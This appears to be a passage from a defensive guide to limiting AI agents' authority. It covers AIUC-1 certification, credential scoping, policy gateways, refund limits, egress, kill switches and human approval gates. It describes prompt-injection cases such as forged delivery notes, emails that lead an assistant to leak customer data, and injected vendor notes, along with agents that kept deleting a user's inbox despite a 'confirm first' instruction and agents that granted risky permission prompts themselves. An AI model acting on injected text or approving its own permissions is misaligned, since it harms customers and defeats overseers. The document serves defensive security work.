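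For coding agents, the July edition includes A008, on credentials, and B010, on secure patterns in generated code. Resilient Cyber's description of an earlier edition includes neither, ending group A at A007 and group B at B009. B010 covers safer database queries and login code, and checks on the software packages an agent suggests. These measures improve the code the agent writes but do little to limit what it can do while writing it. A sandbox for the code it runs, which is a supplemental control under B006, would limit the agent more.

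AIUC has also retired requirements E007 and E014 and merged them into E004 and E017. B006, D003 and D004 kept their numbers, but a contract that cites any requirement should also give the edition's date.

The July edition also covers changes to the agent better than many general audits do. E004 requires a company to define which changes need approval, name someone accountable for each and document the approval. AIUC's list of changes includes switching models, materially rewriting the system prompt, and adding or removing guardrails. E004 doesn't itself require outside testers to repeat their tests after each change, so an agent could run on a new model for up to three months before the next scheduled retest.

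### What certified companies publish

UiPath, which sells automation software, is fairly specific about scope in its announcement. It says third-party evaluators tested three products, Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot, across more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios. It also names Schellman as the auditor and mentions continuing quarterly evaluations.

The announcement omits how many of the attacks succeeded, how serious the failures were, what UiPath changed as a result, and which models and tools the agents had during the tests. Without those details, the figure of 2,000 scenarios is hard to interpret. If AIUC had divided them evenly among the three products and five kinds of risk (hallucination, prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful output), it would have run about 130 scenarios on unsafe tool calls for each product, but the real division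 could be quite different.

Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for audit firms, disclosed even less about the tests on its own product. Its announcement names the certified product as Field Agents and describes the certification as involving "thousands of adversarial scenarios", but gives no results and no number of scenarios for its own agents. The most recent example is BlackLine, which said in November that it was the first platform for agent-run financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

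Companies have some reason to withhold details, since a list of successful attacks would help other attackers. But they could publish the number of attempts, the share that succeeded before and after fixes, and the date, without revealing how any attack worked. AI developers already publish similar figures in their system cards. UiPath and Fieldguide direct readers to online trust centres for more information, and a serious buyer can ask for the full test report under a confidentiality agreement.

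Both companies have other ties to AIUC-1. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to the standard, and auditors can use Fieldguide's platform for AIUC-1 audits. Both companies disclosed these ties, and neither tie suggests that anyone treated them leniently. Even so, a buyer might give more weight to test results than to praise from AIUC or Schellman in a press release.

### The vendor's choice of agent and auditor

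In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser regards the certificate as useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, but he objects to several features of the scheme.

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which of its agents to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and conditions of use are in scope. Suppose a supplier sells the retailer a customer-service agent in two versions, one that only answers questions and one that also pays refunds. The supplier could have only the first certified and put the badge on the page that advertises both. The requirements in the July edition still don't define the term, although AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary in the same submission.

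Zeltser advises buyers to guard against this by checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and by treating a vague scope such as "the agent" as a warning. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Even a precisely scoped certificate usually covers only the vendor's product. The retailer would connect the certified agent to its own order database and payment service, write its own system prompt and set its own limit. AIUC accepts that a provider's certificate cannot show that a customer has configured and controlled a particular deployment properly. The retailer would still have to test its own system with a forged delivery note.

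Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he thinks promises of a "fast and easy" process have already damaged confidence in SOC 2 reports. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser, which removes one source of bias, but an audit firm known for failing clients may still lose them to a more lenient one. The separate technical tests reduce this problem because they all come from AIUC, so a vendor cannot shop around for them.

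### Whether the insurance link answers the conflict

That concentration is the basis of Zeltser's most serious criticism. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Their inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

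According to Schellman's account of the process, AIUC's staff help the vendor find and fix its gaps, and AIUC then tests the result. This creates a further conflict of interest, because a tester who has spent weeks advising a company may be reluctant to conclude that the advice failed, and may look mainly for the weaknesses the advice addressed.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify unsafe agents, because AIUC bears the losses if it certifies and insures one. Kvist told Fortune that insurance offers a "third way" to align incentives. He believes voluntary commitments by AI companies are not enough, and he expects insurance to adapt as the technology changes.

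An insurer that pays for an agent's failures has more reason to test it accurately than rating agencies had to rate bonds accurately, because the agencies did not normally have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. Insurers have also improved safety through testing before. In the 1890s, US fire insurers supported the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and they had good reason to want accurate results because they paid for fire damage. An insurer that handles claims also learns which failures happen in practice and can add them to its tests.

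The reply works only to the extent that AIUC itself bears the losses. Suppose, for illustration, that passing a doubtful agent earns AIUC $50,000 in fees and adds a 5% chance of a $1 million loss. If AIUC bore the whole loss, the added risk would cost it $50,000 on average, and it would gain nothing by being lenient. If it insured only half of the agents it certified, and passed four-fifths of the risk on those to other insurers, its expected cost would fall to $5,000. Leniency would then be profitable, at least until it damaged AIUC's reputation. Fortune reported in 2025 that AIUC was working with insurance partners, so they may well bear some of the risk.

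Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to measure risk accurately, but not necessarily to refuse certificates, because an insurer can accept a risky agent and charge a higher premium. The vendor sees the premium, but its customers see only that the agent passed. And a policy pays only for the losses it covers. If a certified agent reveals customers' addresses and nobody makes a successful claim, AIUC pays nothing, even though the retailer would consider the failure serious.

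AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, and that certificates should inform an institution's judgment but never replace it. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become a source of "correlated false confidence". That warning applies especially to AIUC-1, because every certificate relies on one company's tests. If those tests miss a vulnerability, all the certified agents may have it.

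AIUC could make its reply much easier to check by publishing what share of certified agents it insures, how much of each loss it bears itself, and how many applicants fail or lose their certificates. It could also let outside testers repeat a sample of its evaluations. Until it does, a buyer has good reason to treat the test report as evidence about the agent, but to give it little extra weight because the tester also sells insurance.

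## Which controls hold when the agent is wrong or manipulated

A favourable test report covers only the attacks testers tried. For other attacks, a reviewer has to assume the model will write the worst tool call an attacker could want, then work out which controls would still hold. This assumption is most useful when applied to one control at a time, because some controls that run outside the model fail too. The published guidance gives few figures on how often reviewers find each weakness, so its lists of common weaknesses are based mostly on its authors' experience.

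### Identity and credentials

Like NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys that no other agent uses. They also want a register of approved agents, with other systems refusing any agent or key that isn't on it. They want the register regularly compared with the agents actually running, which can reveal a forgotten pilot project whose key still works.

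SANS's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations ran agents that need their own credentials. It warns that agents in the cloud often have the same standing access as the people they assist.

A short lifetime protects a credential mainly against theft. Someone who steals a 90-day key may have three months to use it, while a stolen ten-minute token expires within minutes. But a short lifetime does little against a manipulated agent, which can keep getting new tokens while it runs. The credential's scope matters more in that case, because a token that covers only one customer's orders cannot open another customer's, however often the agent renews it.

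A reviewer should therefore ask who sets the token's scope. If the model specifies the customer when it requests the token, anyone who manipulates the model can choose the customer. At the retailer, the login system issues the token when a customer signs in to the chat, and takes the customer number from the login.

Cloud platforms can make it awkward to limit an agent's permissions narrowly. AWS explains that an agent's execution role, the set of permissions it runs under, applies to everything the agent does. Developers can have the agent exchange the role for temporary credentials with tighter restrictions, and use different credentials for each tool. But the broad role still exists, and an agent that can run its own code may be able to skip the exchange and use the role directly, so the reviewer has to check what the role alone permits.

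Developers should also keep secrets out of the text the model receives. The model writes a tool call without a key, and the harness or gateway adds the credential before the call reaches the payment service. A customer who persuades the model to repeat everything it has seen then gets no key. This protection often fails through carelessness, such as when a developer pastes a key into the system prompt or the harness passes the model an error message from the payment service that includes the token.

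### The confused deputy

Suppose the retailer's agent has one credential that can read every order. A customer types in her neighbour's order number and says the order is hers. She could not open that order on the website, but when the agent requests it, the order database returns the neighbour's details because the agent's credential allows it.

This is a confused deputy attack, in which a user with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to act for her. Nobody stole a password. The database's permission check worked as designed, but it checked the agent's rights when it should have checked the customer's. The insider who got an update agent to delete firewall logs exploited the same fault.

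The remedy is to send the user's identity with every request and have the system that holds the data check it. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its online guide to AI security, tells developers to run an agent's actions with the rights of the person it serves. It also says that the data system should do the identity check itself, even when the request comes through the company's own gateway.

OWASP warns against letting the model write the user's identity into its commands. A customer number that the model fills in is no safer than the "manager approved" field. The retailer's lookup tool should accept only an order number, and the harness should add the customer number from the login session.

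OWASP says an agent's authority should take into account the recipients of its output as well as the person making the request. For example, if a manager asks an agent to summarise a salary file and email the summary to her team, she may be entitled to read the file while her team is not.

Document searches need the same check before retrieval, since a model can disclose anything it has received. Ali and colleagues recommend labelling documents by sensitivity, filtering each search by those labels and the user's identity, and raising an alert when a low-privilege identity retrieves highly sensitive material. This filtering can easily fail when an administrator's account builds the search index. The index may copy the text of every document but not its access list, or copy the list once and never update it, so someone who left a project in March can still search its files in June. A reviewer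 can test for this by signing in as a user who can't open a document and asking the agent about it.

An agent can look up an order using the customer's own right to see it, but it can't issue a refund that way, because customers have no right to refund themselves. The agent must therefore have a power that the customer lacks. The payment service has to base its limits on the order, including what the customer paid and whether she has already been refunded.

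### Why cached permissions fail

A permission check determines whether a particular party may do a particular thing at that moment. If the software reuses a stored approval, it can allow an action after the facts that justified the approval have changed. The support agent in the joint guidance failed this way because it checked permissions only at start-up.

Checking permission for every request takes time, so developers store the results. Suppose the payment service checks that the refund agent may pay and reuses the result for 15 minutes, and the agent can request a refund every two seconds. If the retailer withdraws permission just after a check, the agent could still make 450 more requests, which would cost $90,000 at $200 each.

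The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that a central policy service approve or deny every request, and that the agent provide fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. OWASP adds that a company should state the longest delay it can tolerate between revoking access and the revocation taking effect. The retailer might accept 15 minutes for order lookups and no delay for refunds.

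### A default-deny rule for tool calls

Gee Rittenhouse and Eric Johnson suggest two tools for running default-deny at scale, according to Help Net Security. One is Cedar and the other is Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that evaluates similar rules. In Cedar, adapted from AWS's examples, the retailer's limit could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
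  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The `principal` is whoever makes the request, the `action` is the tool, and the `resource` is the gateway the call goes through (its full address is shortened here). The conditions after `when` require the refund agent's username and an amount from $1 to $200. If this is the only rule, the gateway refuses everything else, including gift cards, even if nobody thought of them when writing the rule. A `forbid` rule added later would override this permission wherever both applied.

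Small details can change what such a rule does. Without the condition that the amount exceed zero, a refund of minus $500 would pass, and a badly written payment service might charge the customer. The limit must also use the same units as the tool. AWS's sample tool takes whole dollars. A retailer that counts in cents would need a limit of 20000 to cap refunds at $200, but the same limit on a tool that counts in dollars would allow refunds of $20,000.

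Teams that don't know Cedar can write a policy in plain English and have AWS's service convert it. Almost the same sentence could therefore be put in a system prompt, where the model may ignore it, or be converted into a rule that the gateway enforces. AWS warns that such policies must be unambiguous and tells users to verify the result. Somebody needs to read the generated rule because the gateway would enforce a conversion mistake just as reliably as the intended limit.

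A correct rule may also be switched off. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows how to build a refund tool that allows amounts below $1,000, then gives a $500 request that the policy should allow and a $2,000 request that it should deny. If the policy has no effect, the tutorial says to check that the engine is in ENFORCE mode. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes the alternative, LOG_ONLY, which records decisions without blocking anything. That mode is useful for tuning a rule before launch, but if the retailer forgets to change it, the log will record denials for refunds that are still paid. A reviewer should compare the denials with the payment records.

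The AWS tutorial also leaves its gateway open to unauthenticated callers to keep the example simple, and says to add authentication in production. A team that copied the set-up unchanged would let anyone who could reach the gateway request refunds without having to manipulate the agent.

Rules that rely on tool names are fragile. In Ali and colleagues' sample code, a check for sessions without write access blocks tools whose names begin with "update_". The refund tool is called "issue_refund", so the check would let it through. A separate list of allowed tools blocks it, but a developer who later added the refund tool to that list might wrongly expect the write check to block refunds in sessions without write access.

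The policy engine can also fail to respond. If the gateway then allows the call, an attacker can remove the limit by overloading the engine. OWASP recommends failing closed, which means refusing every call until the engine responds. The drawback is that an outage stops all refunds.

### Limits where the money moves

The Cedar rule checks each refund separately. According to AWS, the engine evaluates a policy using only the identity, the tool, the gateway, the details of the call and the attributes in the caller's token. An agent could therefore issue ten refunds of $150, each below the $200 cap, and cost the retailer $1,500.

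OWASP proposes a ledger that adds up an agent's actions and blocks a series of permitted steps that together break a limit. It describes the ledger as a record of one session, but the retailer would need to count across sessions, because otherwise a customer could get a new allowance by starting a new chat. The payment service is a good place for the ledger, since it already records payments and can count refunds that reach it by any route.

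Suppose the payment service limits the agent's refunds to $300 per customer in any 30 days. The first two refunds of $150 go through and the third fails, so the customer gets $300 instead of $1,500.

Someone with five accounts could still collect $1,500, so the retailer also needs a limit on total refunds across all customers. If the agent normally issues 40 refunds a day, averaging $60 each, it pays out $2,400. A limit of $4,000 a day leaves room for busy days.

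A reviewer will check how the service totals refunds against the limit. If it totals them by calendar day, an attacker can take $4,000 just before midnight and another $4,000 just after, so a rolling 24-hour window is safer. If two requests arrive together and the service reads the total for both before recording either, they can both pass even though their sum exceeds the limit. The service therefore has to check and record each refund as a single operation.

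The retailer should also cap the number of tool calls in a conversation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks. These limits contain computing costs and give an attacker fewer chances to find a request that works.

An attacker can also use a cumulative limit to disrupt service. If the attacker uses up the $4,000 by noon, the agent can't pay honest customers until the window moves on. The retailer can send those customers' requests to staff, but raising the limit automatically would give the attacker more money to take.

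### Sandboxes and egress

Policies on tool calls offer less protection when an agent can run its own code, because it may be able to take the same action without the tool. For example, a coding agent with a command line could call a payment service directly if it found a key for that service. The sandbox and egress controls then have to contain the agent.

Sandboxes vary in strength. Containers usually share the host's operating system kernel, while Firecracker gives each workload its own small virtual machine. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes running agents in Firecracker, which AWS says provides the isolation of a full virtual machine at the speed of a container. Removing abilities the agent doesn't need is often simpler. OWASP suggests deleting unnecessary commands and giving the agent a limited set of calls instead of letting it run code freely. The refund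 agent never needs to run code, so its environment shouldn't include a command line.

An egress rule usually allows connections to approved destinations and blocks the rest, but outsiders may also be able to use an approved destination. A coding agent allowed to connect to a public code-hosting site can upload the company's files to an attacker's account there, because a rule based only on the site's address permits connections to every account on it. A request to look up a website's address can also carry data out, so the restrictions have to cover lookups.

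Data can also leave through a customer's computer. Suppose a manipulated refund agent writes a chat message containing an image link, with the customer's order details hidden in the address. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. The agent's environment never makes that connection, so its network rules can't block it. The retailer should have the chat service remove images and links to outside sites.

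### Combinations of approved tools

A company can approve every tool an agent uses and still create a way to leak data. For example, an office assistant might have one tool that reads email, one that reads the customer database and one that sends calendar invitations. The first two only read data, and the third seems harmless. A stranger then emails an instruction to look up the company's largest customers and put their details in an invitation to his address. The assistant reads the email, queries the database and sends the invitation, all of which it has permission to do.

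The path exists because one agent has all three capabilities that Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against combining: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. OpenAI advises reviewers to test capabilities together as well as one at a time, and warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, since twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A quicker method is to mark each tool by whether it reads sensitive data, brings in untrusted text or sends anything out, and then look for agents that can do all three. The marks need to stay current. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector a new way to write or send, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

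AWS recommends separating the agent that reads outside content from the one that takes trusted actions, and giving the first agent only read access. This works best if little passes between them, because a free-text summary from the first agent can carry an injected instruction to the second. The retailer could have a separate component read damage reports and return only "damaged", "undamaged" or "unclear". An attacker might still cause a false "damaged" result, but couldn't pass on an amount or an instruction.

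Software can also reduce an agent's permissions when untrusted text arrives. Under a scheme OWASP describes, an assistant could lose the ability to send sensitive data after opening an outside email. The software has to make that change, because OWASP warns against letting an agent assess its own risk. The scheme suits an internal assistant much better than a customer-service agent, whose conversations all begin with text from a stranger.

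The refund agent originally combined all three dangerous capabilities. The retailer can break the combination by limiting lookups to the customer's own orders, removing couriers' notes from the results and letting the agent send messages only to that customer. A manipulated agent could then disclose little beyond what the customer can already see, although anyone who has taken over the customer's account could see that information too.

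### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

In an emergency, the retailer can stop the process that runs the agent or revoke its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already in progress.

If the retailer only stops the process, an attacker who has copied the agent's payment token can keep using it until it expires, and software that restarts failed programs may bring the agent back. If the retailer only revokes the token, the payment service refuses new refunds, but the agent keeps chatting and may promise customers money it can't pay. Refunds the service has already accepted for an overnight payment run will still go out. The retailer has to stop the agent, revoke its access and cancel the pending payments.

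Revocation can also be slow to take effect. Some tokens contain a signature and an expiry time, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. A service that relies only on that check will accept a revoked token until it expires. For refunds, the payment service can check each token with the issuer or accept only very short-lived tokens. The retailer also has to revoke any access the agent has passed to other agents.

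Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend acting on four layers at once: revoking credentials and suspending sessions; blocking outbound traffic; disabling tools and freezing the agent's state; and restricting data while logging more activity. They also propose measuring "attack surface minutes", the time a vulnerability remains exploitable before controls contain it. An agent that can pay $200 every two seconds could cost the retailer $6,000 a minute if nothing limited the total.

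OpenAI advises revoking only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem. The retailer could withdraw the agent's right to pay refunds but still let it tell customers where their parcels are. This is possible only if lookups and refunds use separate credentials, as OWASP recommends. A reviewer can ask the retailer to rehearse a shutdown and record when the payment service accepted the agent's last request.

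### The refund agent's controls in full

With these measures together, the retailer's design looks like this. Refunds above $200 go to a person, outside the agent's own authority.

| Control | Who or what enforces it | What it prevents if the model is manipulated | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate short-lived tokens for lookups and refunds, each limited to the logged-in customer | Login system, order database and payment service | Acting for another customer | Anyone who takes over a customer's account gets the agent's help with it |
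| Lookups return only that customer's orders, without addresses or couriers' notes | Order database | Revealing other customers' records; reading a courier's forged note | The customer's own messages can still manipulate the model |
| Default-deny policy permits only lookups and refunds from $1 to $200 | Gateway | Gift cards, a $900 refund, any other tool | Repeated refunds within the limit |
| Total refunds on an order cannot exceed what the customer paid, and the money returns to the original payment method | Payment service | Refunding the same kettle twice; paying a stranger's account | An undeserved refund on a real order |
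| $200 per refund, $300 per customer in 30 days, $4,000 in all in 24 hours | Payment service | Ten refunds of $150 to one customer | Refunds spread over many accounts |
| No command line, four approved network destinations, no outside images or links in chat | Execution environment and chat service | Sending data to an attacker's server | False statements and promises to the customer |
| Automatic suspension after five refused calls in a conversation | Credential service | Endless attempts to find a way through | An attacker who stays within the rules |

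The payment service repeats the $200 check because a request might bypass the gateway. The rules also need protection, because none of the figures in the table would hold if the agent's identity could change the limits or reset the ledger.

A person with one account can now get at most $300 in undeserved refunds in 30 days, and only on goods he has paid for. If he keeps the goods, he gets up to $300 of products free. An attacker with enough accounts could take up to $4,000 in 24 hours.

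A patient attacker could take more. Honest customers use about $2,400 of the daily allowance, so he could claim $1,600 a day without reaching the limit, or $48,000 over 30 days. He would need at least 160 accounts and real purchases to match, but none of the enforced limits would stop him. The retailer would have to notice that unusually many refunded goods never came back. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning such detection, so a new agent has weaker monitoring in its first month.

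The controls do not prevent harmful messages either. The agent can still tell a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe, or promise a refund that the payment service will reject. The retailer would have to rely on the measures that earn only partial credit, or have staff approve some replies.

### What the limits cost and what they cannot judge

Strict limits also delay refunds for honest customers. If a $180 kettle and a $150 toaster both arrive broken, the retailer owes the buyer $330. The agent can refund the kettle, but refunding the toaster too would exceed the $300 limit, so the customer has to wait for staff.

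Before choosing a limit, the retailer can test several on its past refunds. Suppose the agent handles 1,200 refunds a month, and a $300 limit would have delayed 1% of them while a $100 limit would have delayed 25%. Staff would have had 12 extra cases a month with the higher limit and 300 with the lower one. A reviewer might reasonably accept the higher limit, since the lower one would save at most $200 more per dishonest account and create far more work. The retailer can also run a new rule in LOG_ONLY mode for a week, provided that someone is responsible for switching it to ENFORCE.

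OWASP compares one general agent with every permission to many specialised agents with a few permissions each. The general agent is easier to set up, while the specialised ones sometimes fail because they lack a permission they need. Users tend to prefer broad access because narrowing it takes effort and they get blamed when a task fails. OWASP recommends, at a minimum, separate agents for permissions that could have severe effects.

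Controls that people find obstructive can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that they may push users towards tools their company doesn't supervise. It recommends telling operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and widening access as evidence builds that the limits work. Reviewers can reasonably be stricter about harm that nobody can undo, such as a stranger getting a customer's address, than about a mistaken $150 refund, which the retailer can absorb.

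OWASP writes that authorisation defines "what is permitted, not what is wise". With its full design in place, the retailer would still pay $150 for an undamaged kettle.

Sometimes the company can replace a judgment about purpose with a fact that software can check. The retailer could issue the refund only after its warehouse scans the returned kettle. That would stop refunds for goods that never come back, but customers would wait days for their money and the retailer would pay for shipping. The retailer might require the scan only for refunds above $50 and let the agent decide smaller claims immediately.

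OWASP describes another approach, in which a mechanism usually based on a language model sets the agent's permissions to fit the original request. If an employee asks for a summary of a support ticket, the agent gets permission only to read tickets. If software enforces that restriction, text inside a ticket can't widen it. The approach depends on the original request being trustworthy, so it would help the retailer's staff more than its refund desk, where the person making the request may be the attacker.

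AWS thinks specialised agents may eventually replace some fixed limits because they could judge context better. A strict reviewer would object that this puts a model in charge of the limits again. AWS expects some fixed limits to remain for the foreseeable future, because certain consequences would be unacceptable however well an agent had performed. At the retailer, the $200 cap and the filter on customer records could stay fixed while the agent was given more freedom, as it proved reliable, to decide which kettles were really broken.

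## Whether human approval counts as an enforceable limit

The retailer sends refunds above $200 to a person for approval, and reviewers disagree about how much protection this gives. An approval gate blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. The gate works outside the model, so a forged delivery note can't change what it requires. But a person who approves a request without understanding it adds little protection, and the agent often writes the summary that the person reads. Anyone who manipulates the agent may therefore be able to mislead the approver too.

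The disagreement is easier to settle if a reviewer assesses the approval requirement separately from the approver's judgment. Software can guarantee that no refund above $200 goes out without a supervisor's approval, but not that the supervisor decides well. A reviewer can accept a well-built approval requirement as an enforceable limit on who decides, then look for evidence of how well supervisors decide.

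### The conditions on a $450 refund

Suppose a customer reports that a $450 coffee machine arrived broken. If the system prompt says "Ask before refunding more than $200", the model determines whether the rule applies, whether to ask and whether the reply was a yes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

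The payment service could instead refuse any refund above $200 that arrives without a signed approval. A supervisor logs in to a separate approval page and approves the refund, and the approval system creates a record like this:

```
request:      R-88213
action:       refund
order:        A-10442
amount:       450.00 USD
pay to:       card used for order A-10442
approved by:  supervisor 17
approved at:  10:04
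valid until:  10:34, one use only
```

The approval system signs the record with a private key, and the payment service checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the amount to $950, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects the payment. A reviewer can treat the approval as enforced only if the design meets six conditions.

| Condition | On the $450 refund | How a design can fail |
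|---|---|---|
| Designers decide which actions need approval | The payment service compares the amount with $200 | The agent decides which refunds are routine |
| The action cannot run without approval | The service refuses a request that has no valid signature | An old payment interface skips the check |
| The agent cannot supply the confirmation | Only a logged-in supervisor can make the approval system sign | The agent fills in a "manager approved" field |
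| The approval covers the exact action, amount and destination | The service compares the request with the signed record | A supervisor approves $450 and the agent sends the money to another card |
| The approval expires | The service accepts it once, within 30 minutes | The agent uses it again the next day, after the customer has received a replacement |
| A log identifies the approver | The service stores the record and the result where the agent cannot write | Five supervisors share one login |

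Comparing each refund with $200 isn't quite enough to meet the first condition. The agent could split the $450 into smaller refunds and still pay out $300 without approval before reaching the $300 limit per customer. The service should require approval once the total refunded on an order passes $200.

The third condition is easy to miss in agents that operate a screen. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports tests of agents that encountered pop-up permission requests while using phone apps. The agents granted between 20.9% and 63.6% of the riskier requests on average, depending on the model. An agent working in a supervisor's browser could likewise press the approval button itself, so the supervisor should confirm on a device or account the agent can't operate. AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, tests whether the model can complete a confirmation step on the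 user's behalf.

To meet the fourth condition, the service has to check the request again if any detail changes after the supervisor has read it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends. On the fifth, OpenAI prefers giving an agent extra authority for a limited time to expanding its authority indefinitely. A supervisor who clicks "always allow" on the coffee machine refund would remove the approval requirement for every later refund.

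### What the agencies and the EU AI Act require

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They want companies to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior approval. Their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

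The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which would suit the $450 approval. For high-stakes actions, they suggest having several agents agree before a person approves. They advise companies to test regularly whether an agent can get around its human checks. All of this is advice, and it sets no standard for how carefully the approver must read.

Once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine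 produces. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows some exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities. If the retailer used an agent to rank job applicants, having a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking would not be enough to satisfy Article 14. The recruiter would also need to understand how the ranking could be wrong and have the authority to reject it.

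### What the approver sees

A supervisor can read a request carefully and still lack the facts needed to judge it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A vendor's note contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, because the violation happened several steps earlier.

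The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen, to find out what would help. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
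| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped considerably, though it roughly doubled the time per decision. The benefit of the consequence statement is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They had an advantage over most real approvers, because they each made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were unsafe.

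The statement in the experiment came from software that tracks which sources the agent used to build each file, and the volunteers always saw correct statements. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of violations, so a real approver would sometimes see a screen without the crucial fact.

Many current approval prompts don't give users enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the script contains.

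For the coffee machine, the approval page should show the price, the delivery date and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken from the retailer's own records. It can also include the agent's summary if the summary is labeled as the agent's. If the supervisor sees only the summary, a reviewer could reasonably refuse to count the approval as the "independent decision" in OpenAI's definition of the maximum completed effect.

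### How carefully people approve

The most direct measurements come from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

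Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

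Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with its own classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, which suggests that fatigue isn't the whole problem.

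Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a smaller change over a longer period. They analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had proposed for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during this period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have been writing better code, and the study did not measure code quality directly.

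People's own accounts also suggest that many approvals get little attention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

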